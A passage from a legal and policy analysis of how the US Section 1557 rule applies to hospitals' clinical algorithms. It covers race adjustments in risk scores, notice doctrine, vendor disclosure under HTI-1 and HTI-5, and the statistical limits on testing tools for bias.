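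The cholesterol guideline of March 2026 went further, lowering the statin threshold to 5 per cent and adding other grounds for treatment, such as kidney disease and a high 30-year risk in younger adults. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* that the share of adults eligible for statins rose from 39.8 to 54.3 per cent, or 11.2 million more people. Only 2.1 per cent lost eligibility.

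A hospital that adopted PREVENT in 2024 with the old threshold might have stopped recommending statins to people who would qualify for them under the 2026 guideline. Waiting to adopt it was defensible, even though the older equations used race. These studies also cannot isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT changed several other inputs at the same time.

### The evidence for keeping race

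Some scores work less well without race because their other inputs are less reliable for some groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults, mostly recruited from community health centres in the south-eastern United States. White participants with a known family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. For Black participants, a recorded family history made no measurable difference. Black participants had more cancer but were less likely to report a family history and more likely not to know it, so the lack of a recorded history was probably less reassuring for them.

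A score without race gave a blank family history the same weight for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues added race, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. Removing race from such a score could therefore mean fewer screening tests for Black patients, the opposite of what reformers wanted from the kidney equation. However, adding race only slightly improved how well the score ranked patients by risk, and better family records might help more.

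In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They built scores with and without race to predict whose cancer would return within three years. Leaving race out made the predicted risks least accurate for Black patients. The table shows the results of counting patients with a predicted risk of at least 5 per cent as needing closer follow-up. Net benefit weighs the recurrences caught against unnecessary follow-up, and is given as a percentage of the best possible result.

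| Patients | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | Net benefit without race | Net benefit with race | Net benefit of following up everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

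Khor and colleagues concluded that simply omitting race from a score may harm minority patients, but their results are more mixed. The score that included race caught more recurrences in all three minority groups but also produced many more false alarms, and on balance the score without race was slightly better for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone closer follow-up was better than using either score. The groups were small enough that chance could explain some of these differences.

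The economist Charles Manski and colleagues argue more generally for keeping race. A doctor who can predict a patient's risk more accurately can choose a more suitable treatment. If race still improves the prediction after the score has used everything else, then leaving it out makes decisions worse on average for patients of every race.

This argument is strongest for a treatment like a statin, which one patient can take without depriving another, and weaker for a transplant list, where moving one person up moves others down. It also assumes that the score predicts the right thing. Zink and colleagues accept that adding race may not help a score trained on a biased outcome, such as past spending used as a proxy for illness. The gain may be small too, because if doctors have set a threshold sensibly, patients near it do about equally well with or without treatment, and a slight correction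 to the score matters little to those it moves across the line.

Critics of race adjustments often prefer to measure whatever race stands in for, as the childbirth calculator now does. Hospitals cannot always do that, because they cannot reconstruct a family history that was never known. The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues reject race as a stand-in for biology but support using it to correct for inequality, which is roughly what Zink and colleagues did.

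### Facts and errors

Specialists may disagree about the facts or about which errors are worse. The childbirth dispute was mainly about whether race still predicted the outcome once the calculator included high blood pressure, a factual question that more data could settle.

More data would not settle how many children doctors should test to find one more urinary infection. Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, tested the race-free UTICalc on 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, of whom 111 had an infection. With a threshold of 2 per cent, it would have recommended testing 1,719 children and missed 4 infections. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would have recommended testing 731 and missed 20. The lower threshold requires about 62 extra tests for each extra infection found. Two doctors can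 accept these figures and still choose different thresholds, because one worries more about kidney damage and the other about needless procedures.

The lung dispute is partly about facts and partly about values. Better studies could show how many newly flagged Black patients are ill, but people would still have to judge whether finding that illness earlier is worth the jobs that others would lose because of false alarms.

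### Respectable schools of thought

Malpractice law in some US states, like the *Bolam* test in England, protects a doctor who follows one of "two schools of thought". In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania required the doctor's approach to have a considerable number of recognised and respected supporters.

Both sides of the debate over race in clinical scores could meet that test. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 42 responses to a US health agency's 2021 request for views, including 16 from professional organisations. Some respondents wanted race removed from the scores, but one professional body warned that leaving it out of some surgical risk scores would produce "knowingly inaccurate estimates".

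There are good reasons to protect a hospital's choice of score in the same way. OCR has no special ability to settle a scientific dispute, and a hospital should not be liable just because it chose the side that later lost. Punishing every hospital that kept an older score would also encourage hasty changes, which in the case of statins could have done more harm than waiting.

But the malpractice rule protects a doctor's choice however the doctor arrived at it. A hospital that had never asked which lung equation its software used could escape blame because respected specialists happened to support that equation. This fits badly with 92.210, because a hospital that did not know it had a choice has made no effort.

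The usual reason for deferring to doctors is that jurors cannot easily judge medical evidence. That reason is also weaker when the dispute is about how to weigh errors. Doctors know better than jurors how dangerous a missed infection is, but their medical training does not teach them how to weigh a firefighter's job against a stranger's undetected lung disease. A hospital also could not defend a threshold by treating missed illness as less serious in Black patients than in white patients, because paragraph (a) prohibits discrimination whatever the experts say.

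### Asking for a written reason

The better rule would let a hospital choose either side of a genuine professional dispute, as long as it recorded its reason at the time. Section 92.210 does not require this record, but a hospital without one will struggle to prove that it made any effort.

For a factual dispute, the hospital should record the main evidence on each side and why it finds one side more convincing for its own patients. If the dispute is about errors, the hospital should state which error it considers worse, who will bear that error and whether it consulted any of those people. In the lung example, the hospital could rerun a year of test results with both equations and count how many patients of each race would change category. Those figures would show whether the hospital had looked at its own patients or copied the vendor's explanation.

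Some hospitals will treat the duty as paperwork and sign a standard form. A small practice cannot review the research on every score it uses, so a practice with two doctors should be able to write a paragraph adopting its specialty society's published reasons, as long as it checks that they apply to how it uses the score. A large hospital that sets its own thresholds should have to explain them more fully.

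A written reason can also go out of date. In 2024, a hospital could sensibly have kept the pooled cohort equations because no treatment guideline had yet adopted PREVENT or set new thresholds for it. That reason no longer applied to statins after March 2026. A hospital that had written it down would know which decision to reopen, and would need only a reasonable time to change its software and retrain its staff.

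## The duty to identify: which tools to check and what an organisation should know

A hospital can explain why it chose a score only if it knows it uses that score. Scores can be built into record software, laboratory equipment and websites, or printed on an old wall chart, so a large hospital may not have a complete list of them.

As worded, paragraph (b) covers only identifying tools whose inputs measure one of the six protected characteristics, such as race or age. In its January 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) described the duty more broadly, as identifying the risk of discrimination when tools have such inputs. A bare list might satisfy the regulation's wording, but OCR evidently expects an organisation to find out something about the tools on it.

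### From a list to a test

An organisation can take the steps that OCR suggested in order of effort. The easiest first step is to check for the tools that HHS discussed in the preamble to the 2024 rule, such as the race-adjusted eGFR, emergency triage plans and scores for heart failure, cancer and lung function. Each department can then add any other tools it uses.

The next step is to find out what goes into each tool. For a published formula, someone only has to read it. For a commercial product, OCR suggested that purchasing staff ask the vendor about its inputs, both for tools already in use and for any the organisation plans to buy, and that they prefer vendors who answer. An organisation that builds its own tools can require its developers to record the inputs as they work. Part of an invented hospital's list might look like this:

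| Tool | Inputs | Source of the information | Does (b) cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 kidney equation | Creatinine, age, sex | Published formula | Yes |
| Score for extra help | Age, sex, diagnoses, past spending | Vendor's reply | Yes |
| Chest X-ray reader | The image only | Vendor's manual | No |
| Sepsis alert | Unknown | Vendor has not replied | Not yet known |

Because so many clinical scores use age or sex, (b) will cover a large part of most lists. The hospital must therefore decide which tools to examine first, and published research can help. OCR pointed to medical journals, professional and hospital associations, and registries of AI tools run by non-profit groups. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte adds news reports, and advises organisations to judge all these sources by the evidence behind them, as they would medical literature.

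The hospital needs to test the sepsis alert because the vendor has not answered. It could run 500 old patient records through the alert, change only the recorded race in each one, and run them again. If some alerts appear or disappear, the tool uses race. OCR suggested a similar test for software that is not yet live. The test needs many records because a small race term may change the result only for patients close to the cut-off.

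A changed result does not prove discrimination, since there may be a sound clinical reason for a tool to use a characteristic such as age. An unchanged result proves even less, because it shows only that the alert does not use the field for race. The alert may still pick up race from other data, such as the patient's postcode.

When OCR estimated the cost of the rule, it assumed that an organisation could review all its tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, think this is too low by orders of magnitude, noting that the review of the kidney equation alone took ten months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the kidney task force was choosing a replacement for the whole country, while a hospital only has to find out which equation its laboratory uses. Still, a large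 hospital would barely have time to telephone its departments in one hour, and would have none left to test the tools.

### How OCR may judge the effort

OCR listed five factors that it may consider, among others, when deciding whether an organisation's efforts to identify risk were reasonable. They include the organisation's size and resources, and the information available when it used the tool. A study published in June therefore cannot make a decision in March unreasonable, but an organisation that keeps using the tool in July without investigating can be acting unreasonably.

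OCR may also ask whether the organisation used the tool as its developer intended (and as regulators approved, where that applies) or adapted it. A hospital that retrains a score on its own patients, or uses a score designed for adults on teenagers, can no longer rely on the developer's checks. The hospital may also be the only one able to find out what its changes did.

The other two factors are what the organisation learned about the tool and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. What it learned includes any warning from the developer about possible discrimination and anything it found out for itself about the inputs. OCR did not weight the five factors, so a hospital cannot calculate whether it has passed. A hospital has the most control over its evaluation process, and the records from that process will usually be its best evidence on the other four factors.

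### Actual and constructive notice

Several of these factors depend on notice, meaning information about a risk that an organisation had or should have had. Lawyers call information it did have "actual notice". If a vendor writes to a hospital's head of software to say that a score is less accurate for patients over 80, the hospital has actual notice. This is normally true even if the head of software told nobody else, because the law generally treats what employees learn through their work as known to their employer.

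Constructive notice covers what a careful organisation in the same position would have found out. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, the tugs missed a forecast that working radios would have picked up. HHS's phrase "knows or should know" covers both actual and constructive notice.

What an organisation should know depends partly on its size and expertise. A large hospital whose doctors publish research can hardly claim to have missed a prominent study of a score it uses every day. For a two-doctor practice, constructive notice might begin only when the doctors' professional society mentions the study in a newsletter.

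An organisation's own records can also put it on notice. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures do not show whether race or disability affected the outcome. But an insurer that saw such figures in its own records would know that the tool often withheld approval wrongly, and a careful one would check which patients were affected.

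### Whether the rule rewards ignorance

An organisation that questions its vendors and studies its results acquires information that OCR may later treat as notice. If the law demands more of organisations that know more, a cynical lawyer might advise clients not to look, because an organisation that asks nothing has less information on file.

Constructive notice is the main answer to this objection, because someone who could easily have learned of a risk gains little by avoiding the information. In addition, (b) makes looking a duty in itself. Nor does OCR reward ignorance by asking more of a hospital because it has a data team, since the hospital has that team whether or not it uses it to check for bias.

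The objection has more force when the risk is visible only in an organisation's own data. Suppose a hospital uses a score that has no protected inputs, and nobody has published anything about it. Paragraph (b) does not require the hospital to investigate. If it investigates anyway and finds that disabled patients get low scores, it has actual notice of a risk and must consider whether it is violating paragraph (a). A second hospital with the same problem that never investigated has no such notice, and it would be hard to prove what it would have found. The second hospital is better off for not having looked, at least until a patient complains.

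OCR could reduce this incentive by treating a voluntary search as strong evidence of reasonable efforts, and by giving an organisation time to deal with what it finds. It would be inconsistent to credit a hospital for a careful search and then immediately treat what it found as misconduct. The factor about having a process allows this approach.

### The same score in a clinic and a teaching hospital

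Mello (2024) wrote in *Antidiscrimination Law Meets Artificial Intelligence* that making the users of AI legally responsible for the risk of discrimination raised questions about fairness and the effects on care. Because OCR expects less of organisations with few resources, such as small providers, the duty may protect people least where poor, rural or disabled patients get their care.

Suppose a rural clinic and a large teaching hospital both use the extra-help score from the invented list. The details in the table are invented too.

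| OCR's factor | Rural clinic | Teaching hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Size and resources | Two doctors and an office manager | A data team and a health equity officer |
| Information available | Vendor's messages, professional newsletters | The same, plus journals and results for 60,000 patients |
| Use of the tool | As supplied | Retrained on local patients, with a new cut-off |
| Developer's disclosure | Standard document listing the inputs | The same document, plus answers to questions |
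| Process | One-page list, reviewed once a year | Committee that approves every tool |

A medical journal now publishes a study showing that the vendor's score ranks disabled patients too low. The teaching hospital should learn of it within weeks. It must also check its own version, because retraining may have fixed the fault or made it worse, and the hospital cannot learn which from the study. The clinic may reasonably take months to learn of the study. Once a newsletter mentions it, the office manager should check the score's name against the one-page list and write to the vendor.

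Neither organisation would gain much from trying not to know. If the hospital abolished its committee, it would still have its data team and the study would still be in print. The clinic would still have received the vendor's messages even if it left them unopened, and reading them takes almost no effort. The ignorance objection therefore fails for the published fault, but it still holds for any fault that the hospital introduced by retraining the score, since only the hospital's own figures would reveal it.

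The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the clinic's disabled patients may wait months longer than the hospital's for anyone to act on the same flawed score, and the clinic would have done nothing wrong. Holding the clinic to a higher standard would not help these patients much. Its two doctors cannot run a statistical study, and they might stop using the score even if it helps most of their patients. The disabled patients need someone else's findings to reach the clinic quickly.

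La Cava and colleagues propose affordable technical help for all providers and a standard guide that would match the scope and frequency of audits to what an organisation can manage. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has started to offer an AI certification. Its leaders said they had designed it for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). A certificate would help a clinic show that it had a process, but 92.210 does not offer certificate holders a safe harbour.

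### A racial bias with no race in the formula

Identification is usually harder than it was for the kidney equation, whose published formula included a race term. A model trained on thousands of past cases may have no such term and still disadvantage Black patients.

The best-known example is a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. It used the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015.

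At the 97th percentile, where the hospital began automatically putting patients forward for the programme, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Removing that gap would have raised Black patients' share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The developer had left race out of the score. The bias arose because the developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the bias. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. Cost was a poor proxy for need, especially for Black patients. When the researchers and the developer tried a version that predicted health as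 well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

A score based on spending alone would fall outside (b). This one also used age and sex, so a hospital using it today would have to include it in its list. Paragraph (c) would then require reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using the score, and the wording does not limit that risk to the characteristics the tool measures. On this reading, (b) and (c) cover many cases of racial bias by proxy, but only because the tool also uses a date of birth. OCR has not confirmed the reading, and it would be a strange way to draw the line, since the X-ray reader in the invented list would still not be covered.

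Even if the reading is right, checking the inputs would mislead the hospital. The hospital would vary the age and sex in its test records, see the scores change, and never ask about race. To find the problem, it would have to compare how ill Black and white patients with similar scores really are. That comparison requires each patient's recorded race, even though the score is calculated without it.

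OCR itself has not looked only at inputs. One example in its letter is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Race is not an input, but the device can read too high in patients with darker skin. OCR treated it as a tool that may need mitigation, which suggests that an organisation should not ignore a well-publicised risk just because the protected characteristic is not an input. Whether unintended harm of this kind counts as unlawful discrimination is a separate question, and the answer is less certain now that HHS has dropped disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

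### Choosing tools by the outcomes they affect

La Cava and colleagues argue that hospitals should start with tools that affect outcomes already known to differ between groups. They reason that a model learns whatever patterns in past cases help it predict an outcome. If the outcome is more common in one group, and the other inputs do not fully explain why, then group membership helps predict it. A model without that information may make more mistakes about one group. If it has other inputs that are correlated with membership, it may use them as proxies. Either way, the difference in outcomes is a warning that hospitals can see before they examine the model.

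Such differences are often well documented. Black and Hispanic patients tend to wait longer in emergency departments than white patients with equally urgent cases, so organisations should check tools that manage the queue early. AI models that read chest X-rays would come last in an inventory based only on inputs, because they use no protected ones, but they have performed worse for underserved groups. La Cava and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common the diseases are.

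They also think a duty based on inputs gives vendors a bad incentive. If including race in a model means more paperwork for customers, vendors will remove it, and hospitals may prefer the product without it even when it works less well for the patients concerned. That could happen with the colorectal cancer scores that became more accurate for Black patients when researchers included race.

They partly concede a weakness in their rule when they say that someone still has to define a "known" disparity. Outcomes differ between groups in so much of medicine that the rule could select almost every tool in a hospital. It could also overlook groups that researchers have seldom counted, including people with rare disabilities, because a disparity nobody has measured would not count as known.

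It works better for ordering the list than for deciding what goes on it. A hospital with 40 tools could start with those that affect a documented gap and also decide something serious, such as who gets a bed. It should then ask what each of these tools was trained to predict. A tool trained on spending, past appointments or past diagnoses learns how much care people received, so patients who struggled to get care will look healthier than they are. Asking this question would have exposed the weakness in the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The hospital doesn't need statistics to ask it, but does need an honest answer from the vendor.

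### What vendors have to disclose

Federal rules currently entitle hospitals to much of that answer for many tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies software for health records. Since January 2025, its 2024 HTI-1 rule has required developers whose certified software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 pieces of information about the tool available to users. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers must also manage those risks.

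Few other sources of information reach so many providers. When HHS issued the rule, it said that certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals and by 78 per cent of office-based doctors, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. A rural clinic has the same right to the information as a teaching hospital and does not have to negotiate for it.

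That right is about to end, because HTI-5, a rule ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes both the disclosures and the duty to manage risk. It also ends developers' duty to keep the information up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Under the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule generally takes effect 60 days after publication. According to Nonalgorithmic, these changes take effect on 28 December, so the old duties still apply in early December 2026.

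ONC first proposed to remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. ONC still did not keep the disclosures. The law firm Reed Smith reports that in the proposal ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

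ONC is probably right that few doctors read about training data at the bedside. But most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the information was for the staff who buy and oversee software, who are also the people who have to carry out the duty in (b). ONC's last reason is also circular. In 2024, HHS expected the disclosures to help hospitals comply with the nondiscrimination rule, 92.210, but in 2026 ONC cited that rule as a reason to abolish the disclosures. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medical devices.

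HTI-5 does not change 92.210, so hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to learn what their tools measure, but it does change what those efforts involve. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. Hospitals can also save the information vendors provide now, although it will go out of date as the tools change. An organisation that could do this before 28 December but does not will find it harder to argue later that the information was unavailable.

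A teaching hospital can probably insist on such a contract term, because a vendor will not want to lose it as a customer. The rural clinic has to accept the vendor's standard terms or do without the software. It can still send the vendor a written question and keep the reply, or record that none came. This may well count as reasonable effort for a clinic of that size, but an unanswered question does not make its patients safer.

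## How much testing can be required

Once a hospital has listed its tools, it still has to decide how thoroughly to test them, within limits set by law, money and arithmetic. If a condition is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool cannot be equally accurate for both by every measure. A hospital may also treat too few patients from a group to learn how well a tool works for them, however much it spends.

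### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses an alert that flags patients who may have sepsis, and later finds out who had it. An auditor can then calculate several measures for each group of patients.

| Measure | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | The share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags |
| False negative rate (FNR), or miss rate | The share of patients with the condition whom the tool fails to flag |
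| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of flagged patients who have the condition |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks come true, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20 per cent risk have the condition |

PPV and calibration both help a nurse judge how seriously to take a score. PPV covers only patients above the cut-off, while calibration covers every level of risk.

### Why they cannot all be equal

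If p is the share of a group who have the condition, then in every group:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In two invented groups of 300 patients, the alert has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.2, but p is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 60 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 48 | 120 |
| All flagged patients | 80 | 200 |
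| Flagged by mistake | 32 | 80 |
| Patients without the condition | 240 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.53 |

A healthy patient in group B is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group A. The hospital could instead try to equalise the two error rates by moving the cut-offs. But if both groups had an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.13, 86 per cent of flagged patients in group B would have the condition, compared with 60 per cent in group A.

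La Cava and colleagues point out that more data, separate models for each group or statistical adjustments cannot remove this conflict. They worry that developers will fear breaking the rule whichever design they choose, because the rule seems to assume that a nondiscriminatory design is always available. They want clearer guidance on which errors count as discrimination.

The conflict does not excuse a poor tool. If a better alert raised the PPV to 0.8 in both groups without missing more patients, the false positive rates would fall to 0.05 and 0.20, and the gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to 15. The formula's value for p also comes from the hospital's records, which will understate it for any group whose illness doctors have often overlooked.

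### Choosing the error before the test

An auditor therefore has to state before testing which error matters most for a particular use. Otherwise the hospital can calculate every measure and report whichever one comes out equal.

Which error rate should take priority depends on what staff do with the result. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) work through three examples in *KAISEN*. For a readmission score, which decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, they give priority to the miss rate because a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. For a sepsis alert they also choose the miss rate, but measure it at a fixed rate of alarms, since nurses start to ignore an alert that sounds too often. For a score that predicts death in hospital, however, a higher false positive rate in one group could do serious harm, because a false alarm can lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with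 the family of a patient who would have survived.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested their own company's tool for insurers, which recommends either approving a treatment or passing the request to a human reviewer. They compared groups by how often the tool disagreed with trained nurses rather than by approval rates, because medical criteria can properly differ by age or sex.

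That is a sensible reason, but their error rate combines two mistakes that affect patients very differently. A needless review delays treatment, while a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money. Suppose the software needlessly sends 8 per cent of one group's requests for review and wrongly approves 2 per cent, while for another group the two figures are swapped. Both groups have an error rate of 10 per cent, but the first faces needless delays four times as often. The test also treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the nurses and the software share.

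### How many patients a test needs

Once the auditor has chosen an error, the next problem is telling a real gap from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does (the power). With those settings, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

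Here a and b are the two groups' true error rates. Telling a miss rate of 40 per cent from one of 50 per cent requires an n of 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 patients in each group. All of them must have the condition, because a tool cannot miss a condition that a patient does not have. If one patient in ten has it, the hospital needs about 3,850 patients in each group to find 385 who do.

| True miss rates | Patients with the condition, per group | All patients per group, if one in ten has it |
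|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 36 | 360 |
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 910 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 3,850 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,562 | 15,620 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If the comparison group is very large, the smaller group needs only about half as many patients as it would if the groups were equal in size, or roughly 200 to detect a gap between 40 and 50 per cent.

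Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients belong to the group it is worried about, and a tenth of that group have the condition. A hospital that uses the tool on 10,000 patients a year will see 200 such cases annually and reach 385 in about two years. One that uses it on 500 patients a year will see ten cases annually and need nearly 40 years to reach 385, or about 20 to reach the lower figure, and the vendor will have replaced the tool long before then.

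Testing requires more patients when the outcome is rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on ovarian cancer surgery, estimates how many patients it would take just to check a new risk score reasonably precisely, without comparing groups: 416 if half of patients have the outcome, 1,538 if a fifth do and 18,839 if 2 per cent do. A simpler tool does not need a smaller test, because the number of patients needed to check an existing model on new patients does not depend on the model's complexity, according to *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*.

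An auditor can see some faults, such as the race term in the kidney equation, without any sample. A large sample is necessary only when the auditor has to infer a fault from patient outcomes.

### A clean result from a small group

A test that finds no gap may have had too few patients to detect one. Roy and colleagues add that it may also have covered the wrong features, and that in both cases the result looks the same as if there were no gap. They ran audits on simulated patients grouped in 15 ways, including by race, income and housing. The number of statistically significant results depended less on the size of a gap than on how it compared with the smallest gap the test could detect.

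Even when a tool fails on every case in a very small group, the result can be inconclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) discusses this limit. For example, if a tool normally misses 40 per cent of cases, it would miss all three cases in a group by chance 6.4 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the result would not be statistically significant in a standard test.

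Selvaraj and colleagues reported their results more honestly. They decided in advance that a difference of up to 5 percentage points was acceptable, then calculated the range of differences consistent with their data. If the whole range was within 5 points, they reported no meaningful difference. If it was all outside, they would have reported a disparity. Anything else counted as inconclusive. With 7,166 cases, they found no meaningful difference in most comparisons. The comparison of white and non-white patients was inconclusive because too few records stated the patient's race.

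### Combinations of characteristics

The Section 1557 regulations also ban discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, such as being an older Hispanic woman. A tool can work well overall for women, for older people and for Hispanic patients, but still work poorly for older Hispanic women.

La Cava and colleagues examined 198,823 emergency admissions at a large Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019. They sorted the patients by sex, race, age and preferred language, which produced 270 groups. They calculated that distinguishing an outcome rate of 20 per cent from one of 50 per cent would require at least 175 patients per group. Every group based on a single characteristic was large enough, but only about 65 per cent of those based on all four were. Only 20 per cent were large enough to distinguish a rate of 40 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

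The details of the calculation are in a supplement to their article. The figure of 175 is nearly five times what the formula above gives for the same difference, so they evidently set a stricter test. A stricter test makes sense with so many groups, because testing 270 of them at the 5 per cent level would produce about 13 false findings even if no real differences existed. They were also comparing how often an outcome occurred, which uses data from every patient. A comparison of miss rates could use only patients with the condition, so even fewer groups would be large enough.

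If eight years of records from a major hospital cannot support these comparisons, OCR cannot reasonably expect every hospital to test every combination. A hospital can still test single characteristics where it has enough data, as well as any combination where research or complaints give it reason to suspect a problem.

### The one-hour estimate

The one hour that OCR allowed for reviewing an organisation's tools, compared with ten months for the kidney equation, was an average across 266,297 covered entities, according to the final rule's cost analysis. After the first year, it fell to half an hour a year. Nearly two-thirds of these entities were doctors' offices, and only 2,445 were general hospital organisations. If each hospital organisation had spent 100 hours and everyone else none, the average would still have been 55 minutes. HHS expected the time to vary widely.

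OCR assumed that a compliance coordinator would spend half of the hour asking for information about possible discrimination, and that an analyst who knew the tools would spend the other half replying. It put the cost at $69.34 per organisation, or about $18.5 million in all, compared with $927 million for training staff on the rule as a whole. OCR therefore budgeted for a request and a reply, but not for a statistical test. It did not estimate the cost of mitigation because it had no data on how often tools would need it or what it would cost.

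A large hospital could not treat the one-hour figure as a limit on its duty, because the figure describes an average organisation, which is very different from a large hospital. But a two-doctor practice could fairly cite it as evidence that HHS never expected such practices to run statistical studies.

### What hospitals say they test

Many hospitals say they already do much more than this. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82 per cent had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent had checked models after introducing them. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models, especially among independent hospitals.

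| Tested all or most models | All hospitals using predictive AI | Independent hospitals | Members of hospital groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| For bias | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| After introduction | 58% | 38% | 62% |

The share of hospitals testing all or most models for bias had risen from 44 per cent a year earlier, before the duties in 92.210 applied. These figures probably overstate hospitals' testing. Only about half of those invited replied, usually through their head of technology, and 21 per cent did not know how many models anyone had tested for bias. The survey asked about tests on the hospital's own data but not how many patients they included, so a hospital could truthfully report testing every model even if it had too few patients to detect bias. The survey's example of a bias test was comparing false positive rates, which is the wrong error to compare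 for many tools.

Hospitals also have more to test now. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81 per cent of hospitals used AI in 2025, and that those reporting any of 16 listed uses had 9.4 of them on average. Some of these uses, such as routine billing, normally fall outside 92.210. Others are difficult to test with the measures above. For example, a third of hospitals used AI to summarise a patient's chart for the next nurse. A summary can leave out something important, but it doesn't give a simple right or wrong answer to count.

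The cost of testing is much less clear, because published figures are mostly for running AI. *Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system that needed ten people to support note-writing software for more than 2,400 clinicians, and another case in which servers cost over $200,000. Checking tools after they are introduced also takes staff time every year. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes one US health system that reviewed its AI weekly. At the $100.64 an hour that OCR allowed for an analyst, a test taking 100 hours (an invented figure) would cost about $10,000, and testing nine tools would cost about $90,000. A large hospital can afford that, but a rural clinic probably cannot, and the clinic's results would usually be inconclusive anyway.

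### What to ask of a small organisation

Reasonable efforts should not include a test that has almost no chance of finding the problem, because its cost would outweigh its benefit even if it were fairly cheap. But a small organisation can still use other people's figures and be open about what it does not know.

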